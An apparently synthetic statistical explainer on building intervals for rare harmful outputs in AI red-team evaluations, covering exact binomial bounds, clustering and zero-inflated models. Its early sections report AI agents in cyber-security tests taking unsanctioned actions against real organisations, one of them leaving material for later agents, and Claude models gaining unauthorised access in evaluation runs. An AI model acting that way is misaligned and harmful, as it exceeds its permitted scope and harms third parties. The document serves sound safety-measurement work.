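# Uncertainty intervals for rare harmful outputs in red-team evaluations

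## What is counted, and what an interval claims

A red-team evaluation is a test in which people or programs try to get harmful output from an AI model. The evaluators report how often they succeeded, and they should report an interval with that figure, because a different sample of prompts, or new responses to the same prompts, would have given a different figure. The usual interval assumes that every response is equally likely to be harmful and that responses are independent. Red-team data tend to violate both assumptions, because most prompts produce no harmful output in any of the tries and a few produce it nearly every time.

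The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed counts on 4 August 2026 that show the difficulty. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber-security challenge in which AI agents built on seven models worked alone through many steps. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions.

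Of the 122 runs, 10 (8.2%) had at least one unsanctioned action. Dividing the 19 unsanctioned actions by 122 gives 0.156 actions per run, an average that could exceed one, so it is not a probability and should not be reported as 15.6%. AISI warns that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents", since most of them came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The 8.2% also pools seven models, none of which had a rate near 8%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. The other nine affected runs therefore all belonged to Mythos 5, so the share of runs affected was 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero in the 44 runs of the remaining five models.

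A day later, Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reported a count of much rarer events alongside AISI's. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber-security evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. That is about 2 per 100,000 runs, and one more incident would have raised the estimate by a third.

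### From prompts to counts

Each of AISI's runs was one long task. Evaluators of a chat model more often collect n prompts and sample m responses to each, because the model's output is partly random and it may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. A judge, either a person or another model, labels each response harmful or not. A prompt's harmful count is the number of its m responses labeled harmful.

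Suppose prompt i has probability pᵢ of drawing a harmful response, and the evaluators sample m responses to it independently. The number of harmful responses then follows a binomial distribution with m trials and probability pᵢ. The pᵢ differ from prompt to prompt, and nobody observes them directly.

A percentage from such data means little until the reader knows what went into the denominator. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs public red-teaming contests, reported 62,000 successful breaks in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, or 3.4%. That is a rate per attempt, averaged over whatever the contestants chose to try and however often they tried it. It leaves open how many of the contest's 44 target behaviours a determined attacker could get from any given model. Attempts also come in clumps. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe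 38,961 attacks that 324 crowdworkers made on models at Anthropic. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some workers simply refilled a template with one name after another. The attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the ratings peaked at the two ends of the scale, though reviewers who read the transcripts afterwards agreed poorly on which attacks had succeeded. (In what follows the judge's labels count as correct.)

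Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that evaluators must state their unit of trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. Kaur also examines a disclosure that mixes two units, the prompt and the response. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal, and adds that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled. If a prompt was counted when at least one of its responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, so the observed rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

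Gaps like this seem to be normal. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from frontier developers, Kaur found only one endpoint with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate, and no disclosure with the figures needed to judge how strongly the responses cluster. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack works better, rest on success rates that measure different things or measure them badly.

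### Severity of the request, severity of the response

Evaluators grade harm as well as count it, and "severity" can refer to either the request or the response. The severity of a request is how bad the outcome could be if the model complied in full, which evaluators can grade from the prompt alone. The severity of a response is how bad the actual text is, so evaluators can grade it only after the model has answered.

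A request and its reply can differ in harmfulness in either direction. A model may refuse a request for a nerve agent, or give out a home address in answer to an idle question about a neighbour. Ganguli and colleagues used one automatic scorer to rate both the attacker's short description of the plan and the assistant's replies. The descriptions scored as less harmful than the replies. The comparison is rough because, as they note, they had trained the scorer only on assistant text.

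A severity stratum is a group of prompts with the same grade of potential harm. Evaluators have to assign each prompt to a stratum based on the request, before they see any response, so that they can classify new prompts the model hasn't answered yet. Sorting by response would also bias the counts, because every prompt in a group of "prompts that drew a severe response" has at least one harmful response, however well the model behaves in general.

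### The running example

The following invented data set lets us compare methods on the same numbers. Evaluators grade 300 prompts by the severity of the request and then sample 20 responses to each, 6,000 in all. The middle columns of the table show how many prompts produced each number of harmful responses.

| Stratum | Prompts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 18 | Harmful responses | Share of responses |
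|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity | 180 | 156 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 98 | 2.7% |
| Medium severity | 90 | 84 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 1.2% |
| High severity | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 300 | 270 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 120 | 2.0% |

The five prompts with 12 or 18 harmful responses each account for 72 of the 120. The high-severity stratum has none, but it includes only 30 prompts.

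Suppose that every response in the pool had the same 2% chance of harm. The probability that all 20 responses to a prompt were harmless would then be 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, so about 200 of the 300 prompts would have a count of zero, give or take about eight by chance. In the actual pool, 270 prompts (90%) have a count of zero.

| Harmful count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
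| Prompts expected if all share a 2% chance | 200 | 82 | 16 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Prompts in the example | 270 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 9 |

A shared harm probability of 2% predicts too few prompts with high counts, as well as too few with zero. It would produce five or more harmful responses in about one prompt in 26,000, but nine of the 300 prompts in the example have that many. The counts are zero-inflated, meaning they include more zeros than a simple count distribution with the same mean would give. They are also overdispersed, meaning they vary more from prompt to prompt than they would if all prompts had the same harm probability. Their variance is 3.9, ten times the 0.39 that a shared 2% implies. Both features arise when prompts differ widely in how likely they are to draw a harmful response.

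### Four targets

Someone who asks how often the model misbehaves may want any of four quantities, and the example gives a different answer for each.

The harm rate is the probability that a response is harmful, averaged over a stated population of prompts. In the example, it is 2%. The number is meaningless without the population, because the same model will have one harm rate over ordinary customer questions and another over known attacks. Kaur makes the wider point that changing the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model or sampling method will change the rate even if the model stays the same. AISI writes of its own counts that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts".

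The harmful-prompt share is the fraction of prompts that give at least one harmful response in m tries. In the example it is 30 in 300, or 10%, five times the harm rate. Unlike the harm rate, it depends on m. If the evaluators had kept only five of the 20 responses to each prompt, picked at random, they would on average have found harm in about 15 prompts, a share of 5%. With one response per prompt, the expected share would be 2%, equal to the harm rate. Two laboratories may therefore report different values for "the percentage of prompts that broke the model" only because they tried each prompt a different number of times.

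The harm rate and the harmful-prompt share are fixed for a given model, prompt population and procedure. Their exact values are unknown, but more data would give better estimates. The right range for such a quantity is a confidence interval. The method behind a 95% confidence interval guarantees that if evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times, with fresh prompts and responses, and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95% is how often the method succeeds over those repetitions, not the probability that the one interval in a published report is correct.

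A developer about to test one more prompt wants to know that prompt's harmful count, a whole number from 0 to 20. The right range for this is a prediction interval, which is a range for a count not yet observed. It has to allow for chance in which prompt comes next and in how the model answers it, as well as for any uncertainty about the population. In the example, the range from 0 to 2 includes the counts of 291 of the 300 prompts, or 97%.

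Treating a confidence interval for the harm rate as a prediction interval for a prompt's count gives impossible predictions. For 120 harmful responses out of 6,000, the textbook 95% confidence interval is 1.65% to 2.35%. With 20 responses per prompt, that becomes 0.33 to 0.47 harmful responses. A count must be a whole number, so this prediction would be wrong for every prompt in the pool. (The interval is also too narrow as a confidence interval, because it treats the 6,000 responses as independent.) A bigger pool would not help, because as the pool grows, the confidence interval shrinks towards a point, while a prediction interval for the next prompt settles at the actual spread of the counts.

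The remaining target is the total in a future batch, which also needs a prediction interval. For a batch of 300 new prompts from the same population, with 20 responses each, the best guess for the total is again 120. If every response carried the same 2% chance, the total would have a standard deviation of about 11. With counts as uneven as those in the example, the standard deviation is about 34, because one more or one fewer prompt of the worst kind changes the total by 18. The prediction interval must also allow for error in the guess of 120, which comes from only 300 prompts.

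The standard deviation also depends on whether the batch consists of new prompts. If the evaluators rerun the old 300, only the model's answers vary, and the standard deviation drops to about 8, taking each prompt's observed fraction of harmful responses as its true probability. A developer who reruns a fixed test set before every release will see steady totals and may mistake them for precise knowledge of the harm rate, when most of the uncertainty comes from which prompts went into the set.

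### Coverage and exchangeability

The coverage of an interval is how often it contains the true value. For a prediction interval, the true value is the new prompt's actual count. Marginal coverage is this frequency over all prompts, and stratum coverage is the frequency over the prompts in one stratum.

Marginal coverage, the average over all prompts, can differ from coverage within a severity stratum. In the example, predicting a harmful count of zero for every prompt, with no range, is right for 270 of the 300 prompts, or 90%. It is right for 156 of the 180 low-severity prompts (87%), 84 of the 90 medium-severity prompts (93%), and all 30 high-severity prompts. These gaps are mild, but the same average is compatible with much larger ones. An interval that held for all 270 low- and medium-severity prompts and failed for every high-severity prompt would also have a marginal coverage of 90%.

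Those percentages describe the pool, whereas coverage concerns prompts that nobody has tried yet, so some assumption has to connect the two. The weakest one in common use is exchangeability. Items are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. For three prompts, this means that the counts 5, 0, 0 are as probable in that order as in any other, and likewise for every other set of values. Prompts drawn at random from one population are exchangeable. Exchangeable items need not be independent. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, although each card dealt changes the odds for the rest. If the new prompt is exchangeable with the pool, its count is no more likely to be the largest of the 301 than any other prompt's count, and conformal prediction uses that fact to build its intervals.

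Exchangeability can hold at one level and fail at another. In the example, the 300 per-prompt counts of harmful responses may well be exchangeable, but the 6,000 individual responses are not, because each block of 20 shares a prompt. Harmful responses cluster within blocks, so a reordering that scattered them across the pool would produce a pattern that the real process almost never produces. The prompt, rather than the response, is therefore the natural unit for most intervals that evaluators might compute from these data.

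Exchangeability can also fail between the pool and future prompts. Suppose the evaluators wrote their 300 prompts from 30 templates and the next prompt comes from a new template. Every old prompt shares its template with several others in the pool, but the new prompt shares its template with none, so swapping it with an old one changes the joint distribution. The order of runs can also break exchangeability. AISI reports that one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and that subsequent agents found and used them. A later run in that series could start from material that an earlier run did not have, so even the count of 10 affected runs in 122 does not come from 122 exchangeable trials.

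## The case for exact bounds on the harm rate

The simplest valid interval for a count of harmful outputs uses the binomial distribution. Evaluators choose what counts as one trial, fix the number of trials n before they start, and count the trials k in which harm occurred. The binomial distribution gives an upper limit on the true rate without a large-sample approximation. Evaluators do not have to describe how prompts differ or guess beforehand how common harm is, and a reader can check the limit from n and k. The method also works when k is zero, as it is for the high-severity stratum of the running example.

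### A clean result

Suppose each trial has probability p of harm and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all come out harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. For 100 clean trials, the rule gives 3%, and the exact limit is 2.95%.

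None of the 30 high-severity prompts in the example drew a harmful response in 20 tries each. If each prompt counts as one trial, the 95% upper limit on the share of high-severity prompts that would yield harm within 20 tries is 9.5%. If the true share were that high, a sample of 30 would still have a 5% chance of including no such prompts. If the evaluators instead treated the 600 responses as independent trials, the limit would be 0.5%, about one-nineteenth as high.

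Both limits are one-sided, so they put the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. A two-sided interval puts 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit for 0 of 30 to 11.6%. Evaluators should state which kind they used.

A clean result from a small sample is a poor basis for ranking models. In the cyber-security runs that AISI disclosed, five models had no affected runs in 44 combined, while GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35, or 3%. Even if the 44 runs were independent, the upper limit for their average rate would be 6.6%, so they do not show that the five models were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. The limit for each model separately would be higher.

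The guarantee also depends on when the testing stops. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the zero-event limit to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text, and calculates that an audit needs at least 2,995 clean documents to put the limit below 0.1%. The paper requires auditors to fix that number before they see any outcome. A developer who tests a model with a 1% harm rate on 299 prompts has a 5% chance of a clean result. If the developer tries again with 299 fresh prompts after every failure and publishes the first clean run, the chance of getting one within ten attempts is about 40%. The published limit of 1% would then be much less reliable than its stated 95% confidence level.

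### Counts above zero

Clopper and Pearson published the general form of the exact interval in 1934. For k events in n trials, the upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which k or fewer events would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which k or more would. In symbols, the two ends p_U and p_L solve

Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) p_Uʲ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025

Σ (j = k to n) C(n, j) p_Lʲ (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025

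where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials from n. If k is zero, the lower end is zero. Software finds p_U as the 97.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, and p_L as the 2.5% point of one with parameters k and n − k + 1. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Coverage usually exceeds 95% because the count moves in whole steps, so no rule can hit 95% exactly at every rate.

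For the whole pool in the example, 30 of 300 prompts drew harm, and the exact interval for the harmful-prompt share runs from about 7% to 14%. In the medium-severity stratum, 6 of 90 prompts did, which gives 2.5% to 13.9%. The high-severity interval, 0% to 11.6%, covers most of the same range. An evaluator who reported that the model handles the most dangerous requests best would be going beyond these data. (Each interval here has 95% confidence on its own, which is weaker than 95% confidence in all of them together.)

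When events are rare, the one-sided upper limit is close to 3.0/n for no events, 4.7/n for one, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three. A first harmful output moves the estimated rate from zero to 1/n but raises the upper limit by only about 60%. *First time seeing a rare event*, a blog post, gets a similar result with a Bayesian method, with a 95% interval from 0.1/N to 4.7/N when the first event arrives on the Nth observation. The exact two-sided interval for one event is wider, from about 0.025/N to 5.6/N. For the three incidents that Anthropic found in 141,006 evaluation runs, the exact interval is 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000, if the runs were independent. The true rate could therefore be about three times the earlier figure of 2 per 100,000, or little more than a fifth of it.

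The same limit applies to mistakes by the judge. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method for choosing the instructions for a model that screens for attacks. For each set of instructions, the method counts the malicious examples that the model misses and computes a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit on the miss rate.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the interval on a single prompt, where the binomial assumption is safest because every response to a fixed prompt at fixed settings comes from the same distribution. They sampled responses to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At 0.7 they saw no harmful responses, so the lower end stayed at zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and the ends of the interval jumped as these came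 in. They count both features as shortcomings because they want to prove that the probability of harm is above some positive number. An evaluator who wants to show that it is below some number needs only the upper end, so a lower end of zero doesn't weaken that claim. The upper end for one prompt can be high, though. A prompt with no harm in 20 tries may still have a harm probability of up to 13.9%, so the 270 prompts with a count of zero in the example cannot all be assumed safe.

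### The usual error bar near zero

Most published error bars rely on the normal approximation, which puts the 95% interval at p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate k/n. The formula comes from the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. With no events, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, whether the test used three prompts or three million. With a few events, the interval can extend below zero, as it does for one, two or three events in 30 trials.

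Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to check how often different kinds of interval contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 artificial evaluations for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and in smaller evaluations it did so less often. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data to estimate how much the average varies, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

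The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Only 1% of those rates lie below 1%, where red-team evaluators often work and where the shortfall can be much larger. If the true harm rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no harmful outputs in 100 independent trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The interval then contains only zero and misses the true rate, so coverage cannot exceed 63%. At a true rate of 0.1%, with the same number of trials, coverage is below 10%.

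Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too wide in practice. As the replacement, they prefer either a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely or the Wilson interval, which uses the normal approximation with the variance at each candidate rate instead of at p̂. Neither interval shrinks to zero width when no harmful outputs are observed. Their advice seems right for rates in the middle of the range.

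When a sample contains no harmful outputs, however, the exact upper limit is only slightly higher than the alternatives. For 0 of 30, the one-sided limit is 9.5% with the exact method, 9.2% with the Bayesian method and 8.3% with the Wilson method. But the Wilson limit can be too low more often than the 5% it allows. If the true share of harmful outputs were 8.5%, 7% of samples of 30 would contain none, and the Wilson limit would be below the true share each time. The exact method keeps this error at or below 5% whatever the true share is, which matters when an evaluator publishes an upper limit on a dangerous behaviour.

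### How much a clean result should change a belief

An upper limit lists the rates that a result leaves open. Kaur asks how far the result should move someone who is weighing two of them, an elevated rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s, which most of the calculations set at half of p_u. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

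Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

The new odds that the model is in the elevated state are the prior odds multiplied by Λ₀. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated harm rate is 0.1% and the alternative is 0.05%, Λ₀ for a clean result on all 520 is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, Λ₀ is 0.07 and the probability drops to 7%.

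Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean, independent trials needed to shift the odds by a target ratio. This number is the logarithm of the target ratio divided by the logarithm of (1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s). The last column below uses only the elevated rate and gives the number of trials at which a model with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result.

| Elevated harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold | For under 5% chance of a clean result |
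|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |

The choice of column depends on the target ratio, which Kaur derives from the prior odds and from how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay deployment needlessly. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers the unsafe deployment a hundred times worse needs the hundredfold column. If an evaluation can use at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop building larger prompt sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

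Clean results on existing prompt sets are weak evidence that a model's harm rate is below 0.1%, but quite good evidence that it is below 1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of producing no harmful output on 520 prompts. That clean result still gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, and Kaur recommends publishing this limit instead of just reporting that testers found nothing.

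Kaur applied the calculations to eight evaluation suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven of them exceed the 299 items needed at a rate of 1%, and none reaches the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. Comparing two models takes far more data than bounding the rate for one. Evaluators would need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. With the eight suites, they would detect it between 15% and 59% of the time. The audit considers only the size of each suite, so it doesn't show which suite is better. Two of the eight are not designed to elicit harmful outputs, since XSTest measures needless refusals and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

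Many people would expect one confirmed harmful output to outweigh any clean test. Kaur finds that this depends on the rate in question. With one harmful output in n trials, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ⁻¹.

With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful output multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54. This is a larger shift than that from a clean result, which multiplies them by 0.77. The two shifts are equal in size when the elevated rate p_u is about ln(p_u/p_s) / [2n(1 − p_s/p_u)], where p_s is the acceptable rate and n is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts and an acceptable rate half the elevated one, this is 0.133%, and one harmful output is the stronger evidence only below that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, testers would expect about 5.2 harmful outputs under the elevated rate and 2.6 under the acceptable one, so finding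 only one favours the acceptable rate. Whether the model can produce the output under any form of attack is a separate question, because a single reproduced example proves that it can, while no number of clean trials can prove that it can't.

The calculation extends to skilled attackers if a whole campaign counts as one trial. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 prompts with no harmful output would when comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Evaluators therefore need to know the success rate for both kinds of model. They can measure the rate for dangerous models on a reference model known to have the dangerous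 capability, but Kaur notes that almost no laboratory publishes it.

Kaur's paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the laboratory of a security company. The harm rates in it, including the 0.1% in the AdvBench example, are assumed rather than measured on any actual model. The arithmetic is easy to check, since 0.999 to the power of 520 is 0.594, and Kaur claims no mathematical novelty. The assumption that the trials are independent deserves more suspicion.

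### Current reporting

An exact limit requires k, n and a definition of one trial. In Kaur's preliminary review of nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the newest from May 2025, developers almost never gave both k and n. Kaur proposes a template for developers to complete for each model and category of harm. They would report the threat, the attack method, the unit of trial, the exact n and k, the number of responses per prompt and a measure of how similar those responses are. They would then give the Clopper-Pearson limit for the raw counts and a second limit from a method that allows for clustering. The template also includes the success rate on a reference model, the likelihood ratio of the result and the strongest claim the design supports. Developers already have most of the basic counts, but measuring success rates on reference models would often require new experiments.

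System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show little sign of such a template in the second half of 2026. In the summary of its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported only "high harmless response rates". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, followed on 1 September with figures for both. The table gives four of its results for the newer model, with exact one-sided limits added where the counts allow.

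| Test | Result | Trials | Published margin | Exact 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no system prompt | 5.33% harmful | not stated with the result | ± 0.73% | cannot be computed |
| Benign requests, no system prompt | 0% refused | not stated with the result | none | cannot be computed |
| Outside attack, harmful queries | 0 successes | 100 | none | 3.0% |
| Outside attack, dual-use queries | 2 successes | 100 | none | 6.2% |

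In the first row, Anthropic published the complement, a harmless rate of 94.67% ± 0.73%. If that is an ordinary 95% margin for independent responses, there were about 3,600 responses. The same calculation gives about 53,000 for Claude Opus 5, in the neighbouring row, which has a rate of 96.34% ± 0.16%. Either the evaluators ran the models very different numbers of times, or the margins measure something other than simple sampling error. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* used the same format in August 2025, when it reported a harmless rate of 98.76% ± 0.29% for Claude Opus 4.1.

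The 0% in the second row is the only figure in its table without a margin. The normal approximation would give it a margin of zero. An exact upper limit would be informative, but it depends on the number of prompts, which is missing. The limit would be 0.3% for 1,000 prompts and 0.006% for 50,000.

The outside attack came from Gray Swan, which aimed an automated attacker at 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses. The card gives a numerator and a denominator counted in queries, a sensible unit, so a reader can calculate the interval. Other outside testers reported their effort in requests. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours and never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. For 6,500 trials without a success, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.05%, but requests that build on earlier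 replies are not independent trials.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks later. Its summary describes the harmless rate as "slightly lower" than Opus 5's, and the election-integrity results as lower but within the margin of error. A difference within the margin of error may mean that two models behave alike or that the test was too small to tell them apart, and readers need the counts to know which.

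### If the trials are not independent

The serious objection to exact bounds is that their coverage guarantee requires independent trials, and red-team responses are not independent. The guarantee therefore does not hold for a Clopper-Pearson limit computed from 600 clustered responses. Bowyer and colleagues ran a second simulation in which questions came in groups of similar difficulty. The Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals both ignore the grouping, and neither had the right coverage across sample sizes. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups had the right coverage.

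Evaluators can address the objection by treating each prompt as one trial. If they draw prompts independently from a population and record whether any of the 20 responses to each prompt was harmful, the number of affected prompts follows a binomial distribution, no matter how strongly responses to the same prompt are correlated. The interval of 7% to 14% for the whole pool and the limit of 9.5% for the high-severity stratum therefore remain valid. The 9.5% is also a valid upper limit on the harm rate in that stratum, because the chance of at least one harmful response in 20 is at least as high as the chance that a single response is harmful.

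Without some assumption about how prompts differ, 600 clean responses give no better limit on the harm rate than 30 would. If 9.5% of high-severity prompts drew a harmful response every time and the rest never did, a sample of 30 prompts would miss all the bad ones 5% of the time, whether the evaluators sampled one response to each prompt or a thousand. The limit of 0.5% is right only if every prompt has the same harm probability, and these probabilities vary widely across the pool as a whole.

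To bound the harm rate over the whole pool, the evaluators could keep the first response to each prompt and discard the other 19. The 300 remaining responses are independent if the prompts are. On average, six of them would be harmful, and six in 300 gives an exact interval from 0.7% to 4.3%. The textbook interval from all 6,000 responses, 1.65% to 2.35%, is a fifth as wide but has no guaranteed coverage.

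Sometimes even the prompt is too small a unit to treat as the trial. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* warns that a shared origin of prompts can invalidate the binomial model, and the influence-operations test in Anthropic's September card shows how much the choice of trial can change the upper limit. That test has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. If none of the 160 conversations failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.9% with the conversation as the trial. With the scenario as the trial, the limit on the share of scenarios that produce at least one failure in 10 conversations would be 17%. If the 30 high-severity prompts in the example came from three templates and none produced a failure, the limit with the template as the trial would be 63%.

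Moving to a larger unit keeps the guarantee but loses precision, which evaluators may badly need when an expert takes hours to write each high-severity prompt. They can recover some of that precision from the same data only by assuming something about how harm probabilities vary from prompt to prompt.

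## The case for modelling the differences between prompts

Exact bounds are wide because they hold however much prompts differ from one another. An evaluator can instead estimate those differences with a statistical model. This lets the evaluator use all 6,000 responses in the running example, instead of one per prompt, and estimate how likely a prompt that has produced no harmful outputs so far is to produce one later. But the evaluator can check only some of the model's assumptions against the data.

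### The design effect

Two responses to the same prompt tend to agree, and the correlation between them, ρ, measures how strongly. It is 0 if every prompt has the same harm probability and 1 if every prompt either always draws harm or never does. With m responses per prompt, this clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated harm rate by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

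D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Evaluators can estimate D by dividing the observed variance of the harmful counts by the variance that independent responses would have. In the example, D is 3.93 divided by 0.39, or about 10, which gives a ρ of 0.47. The 6,000 responses estimate the harm rate about as precisely as 600 independent ones would, so the 95% interval widens from 1.65%–2.35% to 0.9%–3.1%. Even a ρ of 0.1 would give a design effect of 2.9 with 20 responses per prompt. Kaur applies the formula one level up, to prompts written from shared templates. In families of 25 prompts with a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the nominal size.

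The wider interval is an improvement, but it depends on very few prompts. Without the two prompts that drew 18 harmful responses each, the estimated rate would be 1.4% instead of 2.0%. If two in every 300 prompts in the population are like these, a new pool of 300 has a 13% chance of containing none. Both the estimate and its standard error would then tend to be too low, so the interval would miss the true rate more often than its stated confidence level implies.

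### The Claude 2 disclosure

A reader can calculate a design effect only if the developer publishes the number of harmful responses for each prompt. The model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, does not give these numbers. As described earlier, the card counts 4 prompts out of 328 and mentions five responses to each. These figures fit a case where each of the four prompts drew one harmful response, which gives a design effect of about 1 and makes the 1,640 responses effectively independent. They also fit a case where each drew five, which gives a design effect of 5 and an effective sample of 328.

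Kaur points to the card's one clue, a remark that one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. This describes, in words, a correlation within a prompt. If "about half" means two or three out of five, there were between 5 and 18 harmful responses in total, so the observed rate per response was between 0.3% and 1.1%. That is still almost a fourfold range for the quantity that matters most to users.

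Press coverage then left out the repeated sampling. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response in four of the 328 cases, as if each prompt had received a single reply. Anthropic announced that Claude 2 was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal red-team evaluation, but gave no counts beside the claim. On a test of 328 prompts, the difference between 4 and 8 failures would be little more than one standard error.

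### What a zero means

Beta-binomial, zero-inflated and hurdle models describe the differences between prompts, whereas the design effect only widens the interval. The models differ mainly in what they assume about a prompt with no harmful responses.

The beta-binomial model treats each prompt's harm probability as a random draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Given that probability, the harmful count Y is binomial. Averaging over the draws gives

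P(Y = k) = C(m, k) B(k + α, m − k + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. The harm rate is α/(α + β), and ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). Every prompt has some chance of drawing harm under this model, so every zero is partly luck, even if the luck was close to certain.

A zero-inflated model adds a class of prompts that never draw harm. A fraction π of prompts belongs to that class and the others follow an ordinary count distribution. With a binomial distribution, and harm probability q for each susceptible prompt, the model is

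P(Y = 0) = π + (1 − π)(1 − q)ᵐ

P(Y = k) = (1 − π) C(m, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ᵐ⁻ᵏ for k ≥ 1.

The Poisson version replaces the binomial probabilities with e^(−λ) λᵏ/k!, where λ is the average count for a susceptible prompt. It is a good approximation when q is small, although it gives some probability to counts above m. In both versions, a count of zero can come from a safe prompt or from a susceptible one whose m outputs all happened to be harmless.

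A hurdle model separates zeros from positive counts. A prompt has a positive count with probability θ, and positive counts follow some distribution f with its zero removed:

P(Y = 0) = 1 − θ

P(Y = k) = θ f(k) / (1 − f(0)) for k ≥ 1.

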